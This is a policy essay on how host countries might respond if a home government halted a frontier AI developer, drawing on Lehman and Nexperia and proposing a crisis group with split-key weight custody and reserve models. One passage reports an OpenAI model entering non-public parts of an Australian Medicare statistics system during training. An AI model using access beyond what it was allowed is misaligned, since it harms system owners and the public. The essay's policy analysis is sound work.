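Even close partners cannot count on being told. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5, would not get to test the two companies' new models. About two weeks later, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed reports that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from such tests. If Britain's access depends on informal permission that can change within weeks, a small country with no testing institute should expect even less access.

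### The first days and weeks

At least one host government would probably order the developer, or the company that rents it machines, to keep everything in the country. Japan's regulator did this to Lehman within minutes of LBHI's filing, and other regulators imposed restrictions within days. AI regulators would be slower, because few of them have a power designed for this purpose and few would know what was stored in which data centre.

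The Dutch order to Nexperia is a plausible model. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*, a law firm's summary, the order barred the company for a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the chief executive had allegedly been moving assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. Under the Goods Availability Act, a minister can require a company to keep goods where they are and in good condition. That power would clearly cover a server, but it might not cover an AI service.

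A host would have less reason to stop weights from leaving than to stop cash, because the developer can send a copy abroad without taking anything from the host. The host would worry more about deletion, so its order would probably forbid the company to delete or alter the weights. Chips are more like cash, because a country that loses them also loses the ability to run other models on them. A democratic government could hardly stop engineers from emigrating, but it could forbid the company to dismiss or transfer them. Nexperia says the Dutch order barred it from firing its executives without permission.

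These orders might not be public at first. The Dutch government announced its order 12 days after issuing it (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). So a first week without announcements after a halt would be weak evidence that no host had acted.

Once officials had secured a data centre, they would want its passwords and keys. LBIE's administrators spent years negotiating over systems that other companies controlled. A host government could probably get whatever keys a cloud company's local staff held, but it would get much less from the developer's own employees. The June order barred even Anthropic's foreign staff from the two models, so after a similar order an engineer in Munich might have no working login to hand over.

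Nexperia's Chinese managers did not need head office's cooperation. In *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia's head office accuses them of misappropriating corporate seals, which companies in China use to authorise documents, and of telling customers to pay into unauthorised bank accounts. Seals and bank accounts give local managers much of what they need to run a packaging plant, but would not let an AI developer's local managers decrypt a model.

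Hosts might also put their own users first, as Japan did with Lehman's local creditors and Iceland did with its banks' domestic depositors. With AI, this would depend on a shortage of computing capacity, which a halt could cause by sending customers to other developers.

Suppose the halted developer served 30% of all use, and its competitors served the rest while running at 85% of their capacity. The competitors could then meet about 82% of total demand, leaving about 18% unserved until someone loaded other models onto the halted developer's idle chips. A government whose hospitals were among the unserved users could order data centres on its territory to serve them before customers abroad. Countries without data centres would be worst off because they could not give such an order.

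This is one of the weaker predictions, because the owners of the chips might end the shortage before any government acted. In June 2026 the home government chose who got Mythos 5 back first, after refusing Britain an exemption. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (Human Events, 2026), a second-hand report, says the refusal applied to all G7 allies.

The developer's local subsidiaries would be in financial trouble within weeks. A subsidiary that sells access to a model depends on its parent even more than LBIE did, since it has nothing to sell once the model stops. It could survive for a while if its parent kept paying its bills or if it had another model to offer.

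Nexperia's Chinese unit is a counterexample. On the evening of 3 March 2026, head office disabled the office accounts of the unit's employees. They lost access to Office 365 and to SAP, software many companies use for orders, stock and accounts, according to SemiMedia's *Nexperia China resumes major operations after brief disruption by Nexperia B.V* (2026). The disruption affected part of production, but three days later the unit said that most operations had resumed. According to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026), which cites Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, the unit had its own SAP system by the end of August.

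The unit had time to prepare. In *Nexperia NL denies frustrating Chinese production* (Roos, 2026), head office says the unit had been separating its systems since late 2025, introducing its own email addresses and moving more than 100 computers and other devices to a different network. Head office also denies locking any manufacturing systems. An AI subsidiary would be much less likely to recover this way, because five months of preparation would not give it a model.

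Rumours could push a local unit to break away before head office cut it off. In mid-October 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Wingtech's Nexperia China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Parent* (2025), rumours circulated that Nexperia's head office had stopped paying its Chinese staff and cut their access. An employee said wages had arrived on time and work was normal. Three days later the unit published its statement telling staff to ignore Dutch instructions. The rumours may not have caused the break, but a developer that kept paying its foreign staff, and told them so, would give them less reason to defect.

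### The following months

If the halt lasted, courts in different countries would probably give the developer conflicting orders. A customer might persuade a local judge to order the developer to preserve the customer's customised model, while the home government demanded that it destroy every copy. English and American courts took eleven years to reach similar results on Lehman's flip clauses, even though neither government was trying to influence the outcome.

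Nexperia's head office and its owner, Wingtech, have been fighting in Dutch and Chinese courts. In May 2026 Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and to regain control. The Chinese court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets, along with stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. In November a Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims in China and not to enforce a Chinese freezing order, with penalties of up to €300 million, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech said the ruling had no legal effect in China.

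Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia has won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the European Union. Courts could similarly decide who may use an AI model in each territory. Such rulings would bind cloud companies and hospitals, which have local assets to lose, but would do little to stop someone from secretly using a copy they already had.

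But courts are slow. Wingtech's lawsuit came almost eight months after the Dutch order, and the Dutch ruling against it came nearly six months later. A halt of only a few weeks would probably lead to lawsuits but no conflicting rulings. Judges may also hesitate to overrule a government on national security.

Governments would probably relax their orders before the courts had finished. The United States lifted its restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on Nexperia after 50. Both kept some control. The Commerce Department can reimpose its restrictions, and Loyens & Loeff note that Nexperia must still tell the minister when it moves production resources or knowledge between its sites. A halt for safety would probably be harder to settle, because a trade deal does not make a model less dangerous.

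A settlement between governments may also come too late to reunite the company. Nexperia removed five Chinese companies from its group accounts as of 1 October 2025 because it had lost actual control of them. In November 2026, court-appointed officials were looking for investors in Nexperia. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says these officials proposed separating the Chinese business from the rest, but the officials deny planning to divide the company.

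### If the motive is national advantage

A government seeking an advantage would stop the developer from serving foreigners but keep using the model itself. A host would see no reduction in danger from joining such a halt, so r × p × D would be zero. The host would never join willingly and would keep whatever it could.

The home government would also want to remove the weights from foreign data centres before announcing anything, so a host government's order not to delete them might come too late. Hosts that expected this would have reason to act early, perhaps by requiring developers to keep a working copy under local control as a condition of doing business. If a home government announced the halt first and left the copies abroad for weeks, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

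Allies would probably ask for exemptions first, as Britain did. Countries with something the home country needed might retaliate, as China did four days after the Dutch order to Nexperia. American developers depend on chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, but both countries rely on the United States for security, so they might not risk retaliating. Most hosts have no comparable leverage and would look for substitutes. Saran (2026) argues in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that Britain cannot rely on allies and should build more of its own technology. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that American interventions will make open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive.

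Hosts would often struggle to tell which kind of halt they were facing. The Cairo Review criticises Anthropic for arguing both that AI needs strong safety rules and that America should stay ahead of China. It warns that safety arguments can become indistinguishable from a strategy of denying China technology. It also mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Chinese government would find it hard to accept a safety warning about a model if the agency were still using it.

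The choice of legal power can create the same suspicion. The Commerce Department used export controls, which treat foreigners differently from Americans even when the only worry is safety. A government that wanted other countries to join a safety halt would do better to stop its own agencies and companies too, and to let foreign experts confirm that they had stopped.

A home government might also halt a developer for safety and then keep the model for itself. In the comments on the forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down*, one reader expects the US government to demand the weights, chips and research of any leading developer that closed. Another thinks there is a good chance, perhaps 50%, that it would not. These are forum users' guesses, but a host government would still have to consider the possibility.

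### How the predictions fit June 2026 and Nexperia

The chances in the table are rough judgments. They assume a full safety halt lasting at least six months, except that conflicting rulings could take up to two years.

| Prediction | Chance | June 2026 | Nexperia | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service stops abroad before hosts act | 90% | Yes, within hours | No, production continued | A host keeps the developer's own service running from the first day |
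| Small hosts get no official warning | 85% | Probably | Unclear, but the Dutch order stayed unannounced for 12 days | The home government briefs small hosts before the shutdown |
| A host bars the company from moving or deleting assets | 70% | No known case | Yes | Three months pass and no such order comes to light |
| A host demands passwords or keys | 50% | No known case | No, local managers built their own systems | Officials take over a site without asking for access |
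| A host orders priority for local users | 40% | No, but the home government chose who came first | Partly, the Dutch order protected European supply | Capacity runs short and hosts still let data centres serve everyone equally |
| Local subsidiaries without another model stop trading | 65% | Not tested, older models kept running | No, the Chinese unit recovered within days | Most are still trading after six months |
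| Courts in two countries issue incompatible orders | 60% | No, it ended too soon | Yes | Courts defer to the home government's order for two years |

The matches count for less as evidence because the predictions were partly based on these two cases. The misses may be more informative. No host is known to have tried to secure chips, weights or keys in June 2026, although the order was sudden and the country that issued it refused to make exceptions. Hosts may have expected a quick settlement, or they may have seen nothing worth seizing. If the second explanation is right, the table's probabilities for preservation orders and demands for keys should be lower.

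### Where the comparison with Lehman fails

Lehman's creditors competed for a fixed amount of money. A host government can copy a model's weights without depriving anyone else of them, so it has less reason to act before other hosts do. Chips are different because two countries can't use the same chip at once, so the fight over a halted developer's chips might look quite like Lehman. The fight over its weights would be about who may have a copy at all.

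A model would also lose value faster than Lehman's assets did. LBIE's unsecured creditors waited until 2014 and were then repaid in full, but a model frozen for that long would be worthless. If competitors are six months behind, a host that spent a year in court over a copy could win a model worse than one it could by then buy elsewhere. Hosts may therefore give up on old weights fairly soon and spend their money on chips and other models.

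The developer might be solvent. Its managers would still be in charge, with cash to pay foreign staff and landlords, so its subsidiaries need not collapse overnight as LBIE did. But nobody would have an administrator's legal duty to protect customers' property or treat competing claims fairly. If a hospital in Norway wanted its customised model back, it would have to ask the developer, whose own government had forbidden it to help.

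That could change if the halt lasted. A developer with no revenue, $20 billion in cash and $3 billion in monthly costs would run out of money in less than seven months. It would then go through insolvency proceedings much like Lehman's, possibly in several countries. Courts can also step in while a company is still solvent, as the Amsterdam court did at Nexperia after members of the company's board asked it to investigate.

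The most serious difference is how much harm a host government can do by refusing to cooperate. A bank regulator that wrongly freezes local assets can cost foreign creditors money and may bring down another subsidiary, but a government that wrongly keeps a dangerous model running could harm people in every country, including those that had stopped. That risk would give the home government a reason to interfere that no bank regulator had in 2008. Scher and colleagues' proposal includes disrupting the development of superintelligence in countries that refuse to stop.

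A host can avoid some of this danger by keeping a copy of the model without running it. An order not to delete the weights lets the host decide later, once it has seen the evidence, and an idle copy does no harm unless someone steals it, whereas an order to keep the service running exposes everyone to the danger immediately. A bank regulator usually has no similar option, because it has to keep actual money in the country to protect depositors.

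## Whether a Crisis Management Group could work for AI developers

A host government that keeps an idle copy of a halted model can wait for evidence of the danger, but no other government has promised to send it any. A large bank's regulators discuss such questions in advance in its Crisis Management Group (CMG). No AI developer is known to have a comparable group, so the design below is inferred from banking. It assumes an American developer that rents some of its compute abroad.

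### Who would sit on it

The most important members of an AI developer's Crisis Management Group would be the countries that host a large share of its compute or a copy of its newest weights. A developer with sites like those planned for OpenAI would need the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Norway as members. Britain should join because its AI Security Institute tests American models and could judge whether a warning is genuine. The European Commission should join because it can order a model off the EU market. The United States would be very unlikely to accept China as a member.

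The officials who can issue orders have to attend. The Commerce Department ordered the halt of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and a group made up only of technical experts might have learned of the order from the news. Each host should send the ministry that could requisition a data centre, and someone who can speak for hospitals and other critical users. Cloud companies often own the machines, so they should attend part of each meeting, as banks do.

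Suppose the developer has 75% of its chips in the United States, 12% in the Emirates, 6% in Britain, 4% in Norway and 3% in a country outside the group. The members host 97% of the chips, but if the other 3% hold the newest weights, the outside country's government could still try to keep the model running. The developer could prevent this by storing those weights only in member countries and serving everyone else over the network. Countries outside the group would then have nothing to seize and no bargaining power, so they would have more reason to arrange a substitute.

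### What the members would promise

A bank's home authority promises to warn host authorities "without undue delay". That is too vague for an AI service that the developer's head office can stop within hours. But no government planning to stop the service will give a day's notice if a host country could use that day to copy the model's weights.

The home authority could more realistically promise to tell every member at the moment it delivers the order to the company, and to send its evidence within 48 hours. In June 2026, London would have got a call at 10:21 on Friday night. For the next 30 days, the hosts would promise not to copy the weights or force local staff to hand over passwords, and the home authority would promise not to order anyone to delete the copies abroad. Any member could act alone if another broke its promise.

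The reporting deadlines in current rules apply to companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. The EU's voluntary code gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. A developer could meet all these deadlines without anyone informing a host government on another continent.

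### A shutdown plan

The developer could leave the weights where they are abroad, encrypted with a key that no single government controls. Cryptographers can split a key into shares so that a set number of them opens a file and any smaller number is useless. Suppose it takes four of five shares to open the file, and the United States holds two while Britain, Norway and the Emirates hold one each. Opening the file would then require the United States and at least two of the three host countries.

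This would reassure the United States that no host was running the encrypted copy, but the hosts would still worry about the United States, because the developer would have other copies at head office. A host that suspected the halt was called for national advantage would want its own experts to check that American agencies had stopped using the model too. Permission for those checks is probably the hardest promise to get from the United States.

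The plan needs two timetables for shutting down running services. If the model itself may be doing harm, all services should stop at once. If the worry is that some users might misuse it, as with the jailbreak in June 2026, hospitals and power companies could keep monitored access for perhaps 72 hours while they switched to another model. Officials cannot draw up a list of these essential users at short notice, so the group would have to agree on one beforehand, with a substitute model for each user.

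Customers should regularly download their own data, including the examples they used to customise a model. A hospital that trained a model on 20,000 discharge letters can then use the same letters to customise a substitute model. The developer's local subsidiary should also hold enough money to cover about three months of running costs, and the host government should agree not to freeze it.

### A reserve model in place of TLAC

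Internal TLAC gives a bank's host authority a reason to wait that does not depend on a promise of later help. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries benefits, such as security and access to AI infrastructure, to encourage them to join their proposed halt, but those benefits would depend on other governments keeping their word.

The closest equivalent to internal TLAC would be a reserve model placed in the host country in advance. This would be an older model that the developer and the host had both tested. It would come with the software and keys to run it, a right to use enough local chips, and a licence that took effect if the newer model stopped.

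The reserve changes the host's decision about whether to join a halt. Without one, the host joins if the expected harm it avoids (r × p × D) exceeds the value of the model (V). If the reserve preserves a share s of that value, the host gives up only the rest, so it should join if

r × p × D > (1 − s) × V

With the earlier figures (€10 billion for V and €20 billion for p × D), a reserve that is 80% as useful as the halted model lowers the required r from 0.5 to 0.1. If r is 0.3, the reserve only needs to be just over 40% as useful.

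The host still needs to see the evidence. If it thinks there is only a 40% chance that the warning is genuine, and r is still 0.3, it would need a reserve more than 76% as useful as the halted model. If a halt didn't make the host any safer, no reserve would make it want to join, though a good one would give it less reason to retaliate.

The chips need not cost much. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the 800 chips in the earlier health service example would cost about $14 million a year. The host could pay much less for the right to take over chips that do other work until it needs them.

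The developer and its government have more to lose. They could not reliably take back a reserve model, and the host might study it or pass it on. The model would also need replacing every year or so to stay useful, and the danger that prompted the halt might affect the reserve too. A host can avoid negotiating by choosing a model with published weights, which needs nobody's permission but is probably less capable. By the arithmetic above, even a model half as useful could be enough.

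### Rehearsals

AI developers could rehearse a shutdown more realistically than banks can. No regulator would stop a healthy bank's payments for an afternoon as a test, but a developer could switch off one model for a few willing hospitals and find out whether the substitute took over, whether staff could use it, and how long the change took.

The authorities should also practise, starting with a surprise message sent at 5:21 pm on a Friday in Washington. This would test whether anyone in Abu Dhabi responds at 1:21 on Saturday morning.

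### What governments have set up so far

The most prominent channel is between the United States and China. When Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, the two countries had not held official AI talks since May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries set up a system of incident alerts. Within a week, both governments confirmed that they would set up a "bilateral communication channel", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

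Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, had already proposed a hotline modeled on the 1963 link between Washington and Moscow. But a hotline only lets governments talk. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public materials do not specify who would staff the U.S.-China channel, which incidents count, or what either side should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

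Chinese and American definitions of catastrophe overlap enough to suggest a threshold for reporting AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues treat an AI catastrophe as an event likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They say this is consistent with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and with California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. The two governments could agree to report anything that serious, though they would probably hear of it anyway. Alerts would be more useful for near misses, which need a lower threshold.

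OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident falls far below the catastrophe threshold, and a channel between the United States and China would not have alerted Australia. Australia would not have a seat in the group described above either, so members would also need a duty to warn any country an incident affects.

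National AI safety and security institutes could do much of a CMG's technical work. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that Britain's institute shares its test results with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that the two sometimes test models together before release. Ten members, including Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched an international network of such institutes in November 2024. The network has focused on testing methods. Its members could help a host judge the evidence for a halt, but they generally have no power over data centres. Britain's uncertain access in September 2026 is also a reminder that a government can cut an institute off.

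The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much more ambitious. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and checks. Countries would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the limit. Intelligence agencies and police would help locate chips, and monitors would check whether each site was training new models or running existing ones.

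Such an agreement would deal with the risk that a competitor may soon build an equally dangerous model, which a CMG for one developer cannot do. The agreement would raise r in the formula above. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it, and that the checks could leak sensitive information. Members of a CMG for one developer would commit to much less, since they would promise only how to behave if that developer's home government halted it.

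China's national emergency plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases since February 2025. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures they will take if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. A CMG could use the same thresholds as triggers. For example, once tests showed that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the developer would have to move all copies of the model into member countries before continuing.

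### Objections and replies

Rival states will not share secrets with each other. Export controls are one of the main sources of American influence over China's AI industry, and Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the September talks left out chip controls. In November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" just after the United States tightened those controls, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Some Americans would oppose anything stronger than that. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns that enforceable limits on American firms would help other countries catch up.

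A CMG would not need China, however. A few allies that hosted most of a developer's compute and all the foreign copies of its models could agree in advance what would happen to both. This would address the problem Lehman's failure exposed, how to divide one firm's assets, and leave competition between developers to other talks. R Street's argument does not really apply to such a group, because the group would not limit what American developers build. Supporters of that argument might still object to placing a reserve model abroad.

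An inventory of where the weights are stored would help a host government, even an allied one, that later decided to seize them. The home authority could therefore keep the full inventory and tell each host only about the chips and critical users in its territory. Hosts could then plan for the loss of a service without knowing which server held the weights.

The group may also fall behind events, since a developer may release several models between annual meetings. The FSB's paper on good practices for these groups focuses on preparing for a crisis rather than cooperating during one. A group for AI developers should do the same, since nobody could hold a useful meeting in the few hours Anthropic took to withdraw its models. Winter and Bullock argue that agencies cannot organise a joint response at short notice unless they already have a secure way to share sensitive information. The group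 would have to update its plan before each major release, and its members would have to authorise the first steps in advance.

The Financial Stability Board's standards do not bind any government, and an AI group would have no equivalent body to write them. Contracts can bind companies, however, so a health ministry can refuse to buy a service unless the supplier provides a substitute, and it can reserve chips from a local data centre. A home government could still forbid its developer to help, but it would have more trouble stopping a company in the ministry's country from running a model that was already there.

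Finally, ministers may ignore the plan. Switzerland's did with Credit Suisse in 2023, though they still used the emergency loans prepared for it. A reserve model, a list of critical users and the right phone numbers would likewise be useful even if every government broke its promises, which is a good reason to start with the parts that work without cooperation.

### What could start now

The table assumes an American developer and the five members suggested above.

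| Part | First step | Who would have to agree | Could it start now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes for critical users | List the users and test a published model | The host alone | Yes |
| Customers' data | Require regular downloads in new contracts | Customers and the developer | Yes |
| Contacts and warnings | Name officials who can answer at any hour | Home and host authorities | Yes |
| Exercises | Switch off one model for willing users for an afternoon | The developer and a few customers | Yes |
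| Location of weights | Store the newest ones only in member countries | The developer and its cloud companies | Probably, at some cost |
| Jointly held keys | Try them with an old model | Home and host governments | Only as a trial |
| Reserve model from the developer | Place one with a close ally | The developer and the US government | Unlikely soon |
| Checks at head office | Let foreign experts confirm that a halt is genuine | The US government | Unlikely soon |

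Britain would be the easiest partner to start with, because its institute already works with the American one. The Emirates may matter more, since a large data center there could run a halted model for many users. But the US government refused even Britain an exemption in June 2026, so it would probably be slow to let Abu Dhabi keep a working copy of an American model.
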